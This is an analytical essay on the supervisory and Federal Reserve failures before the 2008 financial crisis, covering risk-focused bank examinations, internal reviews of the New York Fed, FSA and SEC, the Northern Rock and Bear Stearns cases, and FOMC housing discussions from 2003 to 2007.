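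A full review finally took place at the end of 2009. The Federal Reserve's *Operations Review Report* (2009) praised New York's "superb" handling of the crisis, which the reviewers said had forced it to postpone some ordinary supervision. They also found that examiners at the largest firms usually changed a firm's rating once a year, on schedule, even when they had earlier evidence that its condition was getting worse. Monthly reports described events at a bank but not what they implied for its rating. The crisis explains some of this, but the reviewers noted that they were repeating a finding about lateness from 2005, when markets were calm.

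### What examiners stopped checking

Hiring more examiners might not have been enough, because the job had changed. In earlier examinations, supervisors studied individual loans, transactions and accounts to check whether a bank's assets were worth the amounts on its balance sheet. Under risk-focused supervision, they examined the bank's own system for controlling its risks. The OCC formally set up its risk-focused program for large banks in 1995, and the Fed followed in 1997. GAO's *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000), which drew on examinations of seven large banks, describes how the new approach differed from the old one.

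| | Earlier examinations | Risk-focused examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Individual loans, transactions and accounts | The bank's internal controls and risk management |
| Reason for testing transactions | To check the balance sheet | To check that the controls worked |
| Part of the firm | Usually one chartered bank at a time | Business lines that crossed several legal entities |
| Coverage | Often a standard checklist | Whatever examiners judged riskiest |
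| Contact with the bank | Mainly during the examination | All year, through management reports and meetings |

Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of top-rated CDO tranches. An examiner using the older method would look at the debts behind some of the tranches and judge whether the recorded value was believable. A risk-focused examiner would ask whether the bank had set a limit on such holdings, whether someone independent of the traders checked the prices, and whether the internal auditors had tested those checks. This examiner might also follow a few trades through the system to check whether employees followed the rules.

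The bank could pass all of these tests and still misprice the tranches. If its pricing model assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, an independent employee who ran the same model would get the same answer. The auditors would find that the employee had followed the procedure, and the examiner would find that the auditors had done their job, but none of them would have questioned the assumption about house prices.

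Supervisors had sensible reasons for the change. Large banks could now alter their risks within days, so a careful study of last quarter's loans might reveal little about their current risks. Mergers had also made the largest banks much bigger. The 25 largest banking organizations held about 22 percent of the industry's assets at the end of 1990 and 54 percent at the end of 1998. Examiners could have read only a tiny share of the files, and good controls protect a bank between examinations. *Bank and Thrift Examinations*, GAO's testimony from October 1997, called the changes generally appropriate but noted that the audit office had not fully assessed how well they worked.

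In January 2000 GAO described the dangers more precisely. Examiners might know about some of a bank's activities only from reports by its managers or internal auditors. They might let the bank's own risk systems influence them too much. And because they examined one institution at a time, they could miss a risk building up across the industry. GAO made no recommendations, and the Fed and the OCC agreed that it had described their programs accurately. More than seven years before the crisis, supervisors therefore had a clear published account of how they might lose their independent judgment, though GAO had not found that this had happened at any bank.

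The possibility was hard to investigate in good years because banks with excellent controls and banks with poor ones, like Rajan's careful and reckless managers, may both report healthy profits while house prices are rising. Examiners then have a reason to check less after each clean examination, and they get less practice at valuing assets themselves.

The Federal Reserve memorandum records that in 2008 managers in New York were moving supervisors away from "focusing primarily on the integrity of internal management controls" and towards tracking, as events unfolded, whether firms could still borrow and how much they might lose. Supervisors turned in earnest to these questions about the risk itself only after markets had begun to fail.

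Supervisors had never understood products as new as CDOs well, so they had little understanding to lose. Risk-focused supervision let examiners oversee these products without first learning how to value them.

### Beim and McCurdy's interviews

In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's new president, asked for a candid account of what its supervisors had done wrong. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, and Christopher McCurdy wrote it after about two dozen interviews. They described the move to risk-focused supervision as taking about twenty years, which would make the loss of understanding gradual.

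Beim and McCurdy criticized the new approach for relying on banks to measure their own risks when the banks' data systems were not good enough to do so. This is worse than a bank concealing its risks, because a supervisor can sometimes force a bank to disclose a number but cannot obtain one that the bank has never calculated. Examiners who deferred to the bank's judgment were deferring to people who did not fully understand the bank's risks either.

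Beim and McCurdy also found too much deference to the banks and too much concern for consensus inside the New York Fed. An examiner's criticism tended to soften as colleagues and superiors looked for wording they could all accept, and staff were reluctant to contradict their bosses. People still dispute whether this amounted to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee. Beim and McCurdy's remedies included hiring people who would disagree, even if that made the office less harmonious.

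A desire for agreement can hide what individual examiners understand. If one examiner thinks a bank's mortgage holdings are dangerous and four colleagues think they are acceptable, a report that calls for "continued monitoring" may satisfy all five, but a senior official who reads it will not learn that anyone was alarmed. New York required a discussion called "vetting" for the main examination documents, and nobody kept a record of what people said there. The 2005 reviewers had seen this step and did not object to its effect on dissent.

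The best-known remark in the report is "we saw issues but did not respond". If it is accurate, the supervisors' main failure was inaction, which would support the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's view that officials had most of the understanding they needed. But that depends on what "saw" means. Beim and McCurdy discussed SIVs, along with the New York Fed's Financial Risk Committee, and SIVs illustrate the difficulty. Any supervisor who knew that Citigroup sponsored SIVs could later say "we saw" the issue, even one who had not expected the bank to rescue them.

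Interviews held in 2009 cannot easily separate knowledge from understanding. A hypothetical team that raised 40 concerns about a bank in 2006, three of which turned out to involve disastrous problems, would remember those three best in 2009 and might honestly believe it had seen the crisis coming. It would have forgotten most of the other 37, which might have looked just as important at the time. Examiners also have a reason to prefer this version, because it makes them look more competent than admitting they did not understand the problems would, and it places much of the blame on whoever failed to respond.

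The interviewees' comments about deference and consensus deserve more trust, because they described habits seen at work and did not depend on anyone remembering past predictions. The 2005 reviewers had also described a culture of withholding information, before there was a crisis to explain. However, the report by Beim and McCurdy remained a draft, so it carries their authority and that of the people they interviewed, not that of the New York Fed.

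### Northern Rock and Bear Stearns

Northern Rock funded much of its mortgage lending by borrowing in financial markets, so it was in danger as soon as those markets closed to it in August 2007. The Bank of England had to rescue it that September. About eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. The panel extended the time between major reviews of the bank from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

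The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007 and published a summary in March 2008. They found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model as markets changed, that too few people were supervising the bank, and that the FSA's own managers had not checked the supervisors' work properly (*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008)). *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* notes that staff had also failed to keep records of important meetings. New York's examiners also routinely failed to keep such records.

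Northern Rock's dependence on market borrowing was well known and could be understood without a model of CDOs. The FSA's supervisors apparently knew what the bank was doing but did not think hard enough about what would happen if lenders stopped lending. They also lengthened the gap between reviews, which reduced their chances of noticing the danger. In *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, the finance professor Varma criticized the summary, objecting that hindsight always makes it possible to fault supervisors. That objection is fair when applied to the auditors' view of the business model, but it is weaker against their findings of missing records and thin staffing, which would have been poor practice even if Northern Rock had survived.

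Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that its supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard. He said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board reaffirmed its general philosophy that a firm's own directors and managers were primarily responsible for the firm's soundness (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*). In March 2008 the FSA was treating Northern Rock as a case of poorly executed supervision, and had not concluded that its general approach relied too heavily on firms.

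The SEC's staff knew much more about Bear Stearns. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), by the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, covers the voluntary program under which the SEC supervised the entire Bear Stearns group. The office's auditors worked with Albert Kyle, a finance professor who studied the staff's internal memoranda and the data Bear had filed. They found that staff had become aware of "numerous potential red flags" before the bank collapsed in March 2008 but had not acted to limit the risks.

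Even before Bear entered the program, SEC staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits, but they made no effort to get Bear to reduce them. They also knew that Bear was borrowing heavily and that its risk managers were short of staff, worked close to the traders and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. Bear was unable or unwilling to update some of its models as conditions changed. The auditors found no record that SEC staff had discussed with Bear what would happen if mortgages deteriorated badly and the market for them dried up at the same time.

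This looks mostly like a failure to act, but the last finding suggests that understanding was incomplete too. Staff had identified separate dangers without asking what effect they would have together. They had little reason to ask, because Bear's own figures showed it meeting the program's capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, described the bank as apparently well capitalized and fully liquid. The auditors who examined the SEC's oversight did not recalculate those figures, so they too relied on Bear's account of its capital.

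The audit relies less on memory than the New York interviews do, because the auditors could read what SEC staff had written before the collapse. Hindsight could still have affected which memoranda they considered important. A better test would also count similar concerns that staff had recorded about firms that survived. The auditors said they had not tried to establish what caused the collapse or whether better supervision would have prevented it.

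SEC officials accepted 21 of the 26 recommendations. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox blamed the program's design, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the program had been weakened because firms could leave whenever they liked. That freedom helps explain why staff might have hesitated to order Bear to sell its mortgages, but not why they failed to discuss the worst case with the bank, which would have required no power over it.

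### Was the crisis avoidable?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission went further than the internal reviewers. In January 2011 it concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed, among other causes, widespread failures of regulation, reckless borrowing and poor corporate governance. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, the commissioners wrote that regulators had often lacked the political will and the "fortitude" to challenge the firms they oversaw.

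The six commissioners appointed by Democrats supported the report, and the four appointed by Republicans dissented. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, by three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble and large banks' concentrated bets on housing. They thought the majority had treated everything that went wrong as a cause of the crisis. In a newspaper column, the three called it "dangerous to conclude" that much more regulation would have prevented the crisis, because that conclusion ignored how many countries the crisis had struck.

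The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate 108-page dissent. He blamed government housing policy, carried out mainly through the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he complained that the majority had told a story about the crisis without explaining what caused it. In 2016, Holtz-Eakin told a conference that the Commission had "utterly failed" to give the public a clear consensus explanation (R Street Institute, 2018).

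PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground* describes much that the two sides agreed on, including that many mortgage lenders had abandoned reasonable standards. They mainly disagreed about what would have happened if officials had behaved differently, which no internal review can settle. The majority had to assume that a determined supervisor would have acted early enough and on a large enough scale. New York's supervisors could have fully staffed their Citigroup team in 2005 without affecting New Century, Bear Stearns or Northern Rock.

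Despite their different legal structures, the FSA and the American agencies both expected a firm's managers to control its risks, and spent much of their effort judging how well those managers did it. If supervisors in several countries relied on firms in this way, one would expect a crisis in all of those countries. In that case, the dissenters' strongest point, that countries with different rules and supervisors suffered similar failures, is not evidence that supervision was unimportant.

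## What the Federal Reserve's policy committee discussed from 2003 to 2006

Internal reviews recorded how examiners and their managers handled particular banks. The Fed's most senior officials left a fuller record of their own thinking in the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which meets eight times a year to set interest rates. The seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks take part, though only five of the presidents vote at any one time. The transcript of a single meeting is about 200 pages long.

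The transcripts record what members said before anyone knew how the housing boom would end. They therefore avoid hindsight, the main weakness of interviews held in 2009, though members knew that the public would eventually read them. The Fed publishes minutes, which summarize the discussion, three weeks after each decision (Federal Reserve, 2005), but it releases transcripts only after about five years. *Federal Reserve on Housing (June Minutes)*, a post on the housing blog Calculated Risk (2005), quoted the statement in the June 2005 minutes that house prices in some areas were at "very high levels relative to incomes or rents". The Los Angeles Times' *Fed Won't Target Housing Market* reported that the Fed would not use monetary policy to deflate a bubble. The public could not learn which members had been worried, or how they had expressed it, until the transcripts were released in January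 2011.

The committee set interest rates and did not oversee bank examinations. bankregblog's *Regulatory Discussion in the 2019 FOMC Transcripts* points out that Reserve Bank presidents do not vote on supervisory policy. The Board of Governors decides such matters separately, so officials could have discussed CDOs at length outside the meetings these transcripts cover. The lack of discussion in the transcripts is therefore weak evidence about what examiners understood, though it is better evidence about what the Fed's leaders thought could hurt the economy.

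### How often members mentioned the new instruments

Golub and colleagues used text-analysis software to count terms in every FOMC meeting from 2003 to 2007. They searched for subprime mortgages and new instruments such as CDOs and credit default swaps, with inflation and growth terms as a benchmark. Inflation terms usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, and growth terms nearly as often. Members rarely mentioned subprime mortgages, CDOs or credit default swaps until 2007, when the counts jumped. In their summary for VoxEU, the researchers extended the count to 2008 and found that mentions of CDOs and swaps fell again as the committee turned from diagnosing the crisis to fighting it.

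The benchmark is a little unfair, since a committee charged with controlling inflation will naturally talk about it. But Golub and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Fed's other publications, which were less tied to interest-rate decisions. The Fed and its Reserve Banks published more than a thousand documents a year. Only about two to four a year touched on securitization, mortgage securities or subprime loans from 2002 to 2004, and about five to seven a year did in 2005 and 2006. In 2007 more than 40 discussed subprime lending. Some of the early documents were perceptive. In 2004 Michael Gibson, a Board economist, pointed out that CDOs were vulnerable to a recession and to many borrowers defaulting together.

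These counts measure the committee's attention, which rose suddenly, but they cannot show when the problem began. Worldwide sales of new CDOs roughly doubled in 2004 and nearly doubled again in each of the next two years, while the committee still said almost nothing about them. The gap between the market and what the committee knew about it grew every year, even though the committee's behavior did not change.

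The committee had once discussed a similar danger in detail. In September 1998, after the Fed arranged the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a staff member reported that the fund had $125 billion of assets, financed with short-term borrowing, and $1.45 trillion of positions off its balance sheet. He wondered how the financing "got to be so big and nobody realized it was happening". Alice Rivlin, the Fed's vice chair, asked how many more such funds there were. Members could see that hidden borrowing at one firm might bring down the banks that had lent to it. Yet Golub and colleagues found that, after that meeting and one conference call, the committee mentioned the fund only twice through 2006, both times in passing. The word "loss" fits this case better than it fits CDOs, because the committee had understood the mechanism and then stopped discussing it.

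### The housing session of June 2005

The committee's longest discussion of housing before the crisis began on the afternoon of June 29, 2005, two months before Rajan spoke at Jackson Hole. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005) list Greenspan, Gramlich and Kohn among those present. Senior supervision staff also attended, which was unusual. Two days earlier, New York Fed staff had circulated *FOMC Background Material* (2005), which noted that "our benign assessment of the risks" was reflected in historically low market measures of risk. The staff were treating investors' lack of concern as support for their own assessment, as Kohn would at Jackson Hole.

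Five Fed economists gave presentations, and their slides are in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005). Joshua Gallin of the Board's staff compared house prices with rents, much as an investor compares a share price with dividends. A high price can make sense if rents are high or if owning a home is cheap, for example because mortgage rates are low. The ratio of prices to rents stayed close to 20.5 for much of the 1990s but climbed to about 27 by late 2004, the highest since Gallin's figures began in 1970. In Miami it was 64 percent above its long-run level. Gallin concluded that housing "might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent".

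Gallin's slides also showed why colleagues might hesitate to act on that number. House prices had tended to grow slowly in the three years after the ratio was high. The ratio was already high at the start of 2002, and the historical pattern implied that prices would rise about 1 percent more than inflation over the next three years. They rose about 21 percent more than inflation. An official who had warned about house prices in 2002 would have looked wrong in 2005. Gallin said the evidence could not rule out either further rapid gains or a rapid fall.

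Richard Peach of the New York Fed doubted the price figures. The most widely used index compared successive sales at the same address, so it counted a new kitchen or an extra bedroom as a rise in price. Peach preferred an index of new homes that adjusted for size and features. On the usual index, the price of a home had risen from 2.7 times the median family's income in 1977 to 3.5 times in 2004, but on Peach's it had fallen to 2.4 times. He suggested that rising prices "could be the result of solid fundamentals". His objection was serious, but builders tend to put new homes where land is cheap, so an index of new homes could miss a boom in land prices in established neighborhoods.

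Andreas Lehnert, another Board economist, asked who would lose money if house prices fell. He found that most borrowers owed much less than their homes were worth. A 30 percent fall would leave about 35 percent of borrowers owing more than the value of their homes. On the figures for September 2003, the same fall would have left about 43 percent in that position. Mortgage insurers also had a large cushion against losses.

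Much of this reassurance depended on the house prices that Gallin had just questioned. A family with a $200,000 mortgage on a $250,000 house has $50,000 of equity, and a 20 percent fall in the price would remove all of it. Lehnert acknowledged in his slides that rapidly rising prices had kept delinquencies and losses low.

### Where Lehnert's account of the risk stopped

Lehnert listed four holders of mortgage risk: Fannie Mae and similar government-sponsored companies, private mortgage insurers, banks and thrifts, and the pools behind private mortgage securities. The pools were growing fastest, having doubled in two years from $591 billion to $1.19 trillion. The interest-only loans inside them had grown from $54 billion to $296 billion. He noted that the pools contained relatively risky mortgages but called them "exceptionally transparent".

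That was a fair description of the loans in the pools, since Lehnert could chart the borrowers' credit scores. But any losses would fall on the owners of the pools' tranches, whom Lehnert did not name on his slides.

His figures for banks had a similar gap. He sorted banks and thrifts into four groups by the share of their assets in mortgages, and gave a small-town bank the same weight as Citigroup. The average institution in each group had assets of roughly $1 billion. The capital ratios looked healthy in every group, but no one could tell from such averages whether a few giant banks had taken on a large part of the risk.

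John Williams of the San Francisco Fed then estimated how a 20 percent fall in house prices would affect the economy. It would erase $3.6 trillion of household wealth, about 30 percent of a year's national output, but the problem was only about half as large as the one overpriced shares had posed in early 2000. In his first scenario, people spent less because they were poorer. In the second, they also lost confidence and could no longer borrow against their homes. In the third, long-term interest rates rose as well. Even in the third scenario, unemployment reached only about 6 percent if the Fed followed a standard rule for setting rates, and a quicker response by the Fed could largely prevent the rise in unemployment.

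Unemployment actually reached 10 percent in October 2009. The difference arose partly because house prices fell more than Williams had assumed. But none of his scenarios included banks refusing to lend to one another or a large financial firm failing. The model he used connected house prices to the economy mainly through household spending, so the presentation could have been reassuring even if the banks had been in desperate condition.

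Glenn Rudebusch, also from San Francisco, set out three questions for the committee: whether it could identify a bubble, whether the bubble would do damage that later cuts in interest rates could not repair, and whether interest rates were a good tool for deflating it. Under his scheme, the Fed should act against a bubble only if all three answers were yes. Rudebusch acknowledged that the damage might include a severe financial crisis. But his scheme was about interest rates, and a member who thought they were the wrong tool could stop at the third question without asking what supervisors should do instead. Golub and colleagues found that members did discuss using supervision and regulation but largely dismissed the idea as undesirable or unnecessary.

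### What Guynn and Bies said

Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, was worried about housing in Florida. HuffPost's *Greenspan Wanted Housing-Bubble Dissent Kept Secret* reports that at a 2004 meeting he described buyers who planned to "flip" homes before they were built, and claims that the Fed could have avoided the 2008 collapse by heeding him. In June 2005 he told colleagues that Miami had 114 major projects planned or under construction, with 61,000 condominium units, eight times as many as builders had completed there in the previous decade. In a passage reproduced by Pragcap, a financial website, he said he was fairly comfortable calling some local markets "a bubble or a near bubble".

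Guynn's supervisors considered the situation "an accident waiting to happen in our area". People who quote the phrase often leave out "in our area". Salon's *Alan Greenspan's housing bubble coffee break* (2011) includes Guynn's next sentence, which says the local excesses "probably do not represent systemic national risk". A longer extract in Irvine Housing Blog's *Atlanta Fed President Jack Guynn called the housing bubble in 2005* shows that his supervisors did not think defaults on ordinary home mortgages were the main danger to the region's banks. They understood the local building boom and expected it to hurt local banks. This warning falls far short of supporting HuffPost's claim, since Guynn himself did not foresee a national crisis.

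Susan Bies, a governor and former banker, came closest to asking the right question. She told the committee that adjustable-rate mortgages had risen from 16 to 50 percent of new loans in a year, and that private firms were turning many of the unusual ones into securities. "Where does the market discipline kick in?" she asked. She could not see how a supervisor could fault a bank for making loans that customers wanted when the bank then passed on the risk.

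She said that supervisors clearly could object if banks were buying back the riskier tranches, but that in many cases this was not happening. Her test was sensible, but it would have missed the risk in the top-rated CDO tranches on which Citigroup later lost so much. Although she was the most skeptical person in the room, she shared the assumption of the people she was questioning that a bank had shed the risk once it had sold or avoided the lower tranches.

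Mark Olson, another governor, wondered whether investors in mortgage securities would be "the last to recognize the risk". Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, mentioned the complications of "untested credit default instruments". Between them, members had noticed high prices, weak loans, securities that passed risk to others and derivatives untested in a crisis, but no one put these together and asked which large firms would be unable to pay if prices fell across the country.

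At the end, Michael Moskow, president of the Chicago Fed, said he had found the presentations comforting, and Minehan agreed that they were reassuring. By the second day even Bies was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and what she called a huge cushion of capital.

### Housing as 15 percent of the economy

By 2006 the housing market was weakening. The new chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued for a seventeenth consecutive increase in interest rates, saying that inflation seemed to be the greater risk and that it was "a good thing that housing is cooling", according to Beckner (2012). This was a reasonable view for someone who had thought house prices too high, because a gradual decline would bring them back into line with incomes and rents.

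The committee returned to housing at length in December. Bies now reported that some investors in mortgage securities and CDOs were realizing that the loans were much riskier than they had thought. She expected "noise" in some of the riskier deals. Sandra Pianalto, president of the Cleveland Fed, feared that households would cut their spending. But many members said that house building and car making were weak while the rest of the economy was doing well. Bernanke noted that the weak sectors made up only about 15 percent of the economy.

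That figure measures production, so it is the right one for estimating how many jobs a building slump will eliminate, but it has little to do with how much lenders might lose. Lehnert had put total home mortgage debt at $8.3 trillion in early 2005, roughly two-thirds of a year's national output based on the figures in Williams's presentation. Most of that debt was on existing houses, so lenders could lose heavily on it even if construction workers found other jobs.

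Some people elsewhere in the Fed may have been more worried. In an interview for the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2023), a former official recalled that by 2006 the mortgage market was clearly overextended and it was increasingly hard to tell who held the risk. The official said the Fed's Open Market Desk, which trades in financial markets, was hearing this from traders and private analysts. The interview took place 17 years later, when the official knew the outcome. If the recollection is accurate, one part of the Fed had noticed the gap that Lehnert's slides had left.

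### Ideology, models and routines

Golub and colleagues tested four explanations for the Fed's lack of concern: capture by the financial industry, Greenspan's free-market ideology, unrealistic economic models, and institutional routines. They found no evidence of capture and some support for the other three.

Greenspan believed that firms' self-interest protected the financial system better than regulators could. But in a May 2005 speech he warned that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could cause losses for its trading partners, and former colleagues described him as flexible. Golub and colleagues therefore emphasized assumptions that policymakers shared: that they should concentrate on inflation, leave risk mainly to market discipline, and clean up after a bubble if one burst. These shared assumptions explain why the committee paid no more attention to mortgage finance under Bernanke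 than under Greenspan, even though Bernanke ran its meetings more openly.

Economic models influenced the Fed's policy committee less directly than critics of economics often suggest. Almost two-thirds of the Fed's top officials had doctorates in economics, but they seldom cited academic work, and nobody mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information, at any committee meeting from 1996 to 2007. The models affected the committee mostly through the Greenbook, the staff's forecast for each meeting. Members expressed agreement with it in about 60 percent of their references to it from 2005 to 2007. In January 2006, 3 of the 51 pages in the Greenbook's summary and forecast covered finance.

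The explanation based on the committee's routine is the most closely tied to what happened in its meetings. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so a worrying remark was usually followed by the next speaker's prepared statement. In an exchange that Golub and colleagues place in September 2005, Bies raised questions about the market for mortgage securities, and Greenspan then asked, "shall we break for coffee?" Members also wanted to agree in public, and could spend a long time on the wording of a single sentence about the outlook.

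Staff from the Fed's supervision division took part in only four FOMC meetings from 1996 to 2007, and members mentioned the division just eight times in those years. But in June 2008, after the collapse of Bear Stearns, the committee heard a supervisory report on investment banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of June 24-25, 2008* (2008).

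Routine cannot be the whole explanation, however. In June 2005 the committee departed from its routine by setting aside an afternoon for housing. It invited five specialists and had supervisors present, but still came away reassured. Better procedures might have given Bies more time, but she would still have needed someone who knew what Citigroup was holding.

In the opinion piece *It Was the Republican Banker on the Fed Board Raising Concern*, Calabria argues that Bies, the former banker, saw the danger while the academics did not. Her practical experience probably helped. But Gramlich, an academic, told the same June meeting about rising foreclosures in poor neighborhoods, and Gallin, a staff economist, supplied the meeting's most pessimistic number.

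### Separate conversations

The sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz put more of the blame on economics in *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017). Their 2014 working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, applied topic modeling to FOMC transcripts from 2000 to 2008. The software groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each meeting concerned each topic. For example, "foreclosure", "borrower" and "subprime" might form one topic, and "inflation", "wages" and "productivity" another. The researchers also read the transcripts closely, because the software cannot detect whether a speaker is alarmed.

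Fligstein and his co-authors found that macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole, dominated the committee's discussions throughout. Members did talk about housing, subprime mortgages and financial instruments, but they never connected these subjects. Fligstein and his co-authors argue that members made sense of events through macroeconomic theory, which left out the links between a mortgage, the securities made from it and the banks that held them. They found surprisingly little recognition among members of how serious the collapse would be, even after Lehman failed in September 2008.

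This fits the June 2005 session well. It also helps explain why Golub and colleagues saw few references to theory and concluded that members were pragmatic. People can divide the economy into consumption, investment and inflation without citing an economist, so pragmatic members may still have been thinking in those terms.

However, the committee's job would have produced much the same transcripts whatever its members had studied at university. People who meet to set an interest rate will talk about inflation and employment, and will bring up mortgages mainly when mortgages affect spending. To separate the influence of economic theory from that of the job, a researcher would need records of economists with the same training doing different work. Gibson's 2004 paper on CDOs is a small piece of such evidence, and it suggests that training in economics did not by itself prevent someone at the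 Fed from seeing the danger.

### Could the transcripts have shown capture?

Golub and colleagues' finding on capture seems to contradict Beim and McCurdy's 2009 interviews at the New York Fed because the word has a different meaning in each. One supervisor told Beim and McCurdy of seeing capture set in within weeks of starting the job, and was describing deference, the gradual habit of seeing a bank's affairs as its managers see them. Golub and colleagues looked first for "surface capture", such as bribery or favors in return for a well-paid job later, and admitted that its absence from documents written for eventual publication was hardly surprising.

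Golub and colleagues also consider "structural capture", in which officials may come to favor an industry without noticing it, as referees tend to favor the home team, or may simply share its theories and standards of evidence. They thought this more plausible than corruption but very hard to prove. It also overlaps with their other explanations, since a belief in market discipline could have come from economics, bankers or both. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* calls this kind of influence "cultural capture".

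The transcripts could hardly have recorded deference among examiners, which would occur at the bank, when an examiner accepted an explanation or dropped a criticism from a draft. By the time a view of the banks reached the FOMC, it would have been a sentence about strong profits and capital. Bies could have made her remark whether examiners had challenged the banks hard or barely at all, so it isn't evidence of either. The committee's regional reports cited manufacturers, retailers and similar businesses about seven times as often as financial firms, which is weak evidence against direct influence by bankers. But those reports describe the economy and have little bearing on how examiners behaved.

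The interview is better evidence of deference but weaker in most other ways. It is one person's account, given after the crisis, and a few weeks is a short time to distinguish capture from a new colleague's ordinary need to learn how a bank works. The best evidence would be examiners' own notes, which researchers could use to check whether criticisms made in a team's first months at a bank faded as the team settled in. However, New York's examiners often kept no notes.

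## When officials said they no longer understood, 2007 to 2009

Before 2007, members of the FOMC seldom mentioned securities made from mortgages. In the summer of 2007 investors stopped buying many of those securities, and over the next year and a half officials made several remarks that people now quote as proof that they no longer understood the financial system. But the officials were admitting to different gaps in their knowledge. An official who could not price a bond might still know which banks owned it, and one who knew neither the price nor the owner might still believe that bank examiners had been doing their job well.

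| What officials admitted | Early statement in private | Early statement in public |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what the securities were worth | Bernanke, August 10, 2007 | Bernanke, October 15, 2007 |
| Not knowing who would bear the losses | Geithner, August 10 and December 11, 2007 | Dudley, October 17, 2007 |
| Having supervised firms in the wrong way | New York Fed managers, January 2009 | Cox, September 2008; Greenspan, October 2008 |

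A central banker who admits ignorance in public may frighten lenders into demanding their money back. Officials may therefore delay such admissions, so their public statements can make them seem to have noticed a problem later than they did. They made their admissions about supervision in a different order, probably because Congress was by then demanding explanations.

### From "contained" to "repeatedly surprised"

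On March 28, 2007, Bernanke told a congressional committee that the effect of the subprime trouble on the economy and financial markets seemed "likely to be contained". In May he said that he expected no significant spillovers to the financial system and that the vast majority of mortgages were still performing well. *Federal Reserve Board Chairman Ben Bernanke's Greatest Hits* (Sherman, 2009) lists both statements among many that turned out badly. The list is a hostile selection, so it doesn't show how often Bernanke was right. He was right that most mortgages were performing well, but the lower tranches of a mortgage security can lose everything when only a minority of borrowers default.

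The Fed's decisions suggest that its officials believed what they said. According to *Days Before Housing Bust, Fed Doubted Need to Act* (Appelbaum, 2013), a New York Times article on the 2007 transcripts, officials were especially reassured by how healthy the biggest banks seemed. While housing was getting worse, they allowed Citigroup and Bank of America, two of the banks most exposed to subprime mortgages, to buy other businesses. If officials had been privately alarmed about Citigroup, they could have refused approval.

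The FOMC met on August 7, 2007, the day after a leading subprime lender filed for bankruptcy. Bear Stearns had already liquidated two mortgage funds. A chart in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 7, 2007 Presentation Materials* showed that borrowers with the newest subprime loans were falling behind faster than earlier borrowers had. In *Stewards of the Market*, a book about how the committee interpreted the crisis, Abolafia (2020) quotes an unnamed participant who said that "we seem to be repeatedly surprised" by how deep and lasting the deterioration in financial markets was. The participant now thought the trouble was spreading beyond subprime.

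Bernanke said at the same meeting that it was "an interesting question" why roughly $100 billion of subprime losses had led to trillions of dollars of losses in financial markets. William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed, bet that the upset in financial markets would not fundamentally change the real economy.

The public heard none of this puzzlement. In the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) issued that day, the committee said that the economy seemed likely to keep growing at a moderate pace. (Appelbaum writes that the statement did not mention housing. It did, but only to say that the housing correction was "ongoing".)

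The Fed was repeatedly too optimistic, whereas a forecaster who understands a market should err in both directions. Naked Capitalism's *Bernanke* reports that in July the Fed had put total subprime losses at $50 billion to $100 billion, when most outside experts expected $100 billion to $200 billion. It also quotes the economist Dean Baker, who had noticed that the Fed kept calling the housing slump worse than it had previously expected. In December Dennis Lockhart, president of the Atlanta Fed, told the FOMC that his own bank's downward revisions had become "a pattern over recent months". Outsiders could have found the Fed's pattern by comparing its public statements over time, without seeing any bank's files.

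### BNP Paribas and the missing prices

On August 9, two days after the meeting, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from some of its funds because it could not value their assets. Bernanke (2007) described the episode two months later in *The Recent Financial Turmoil and its Economic and Policy Consequences*, without naming the bank. He said the funds held asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt that SIVs and similar vehicles issued to pay for mortgages and other long-term assets. Investors had typically considered it safe and easy to sell.

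A fund that cannot value its holdings cannot pay departing investors fairly. Suppose a fund records its holdings at $100 million but could sell them for only $80 million. If investors with half the shares withdraw at the recorded price, they take $50 million and leave only $30 million in assets for the other half. Every investor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others, and freezing withdrawals prevents such a run.

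BNP Paribas had full access to its own funds' records and still could not produce a price at which it was willing to pay investors. A supervisor who asked the bank for a price would not have got one either. The bank also had a motive to say that no price existed, because a low price would have meant recording a loss. But other investors took the announcement seriously and rushed into government debt for safety.

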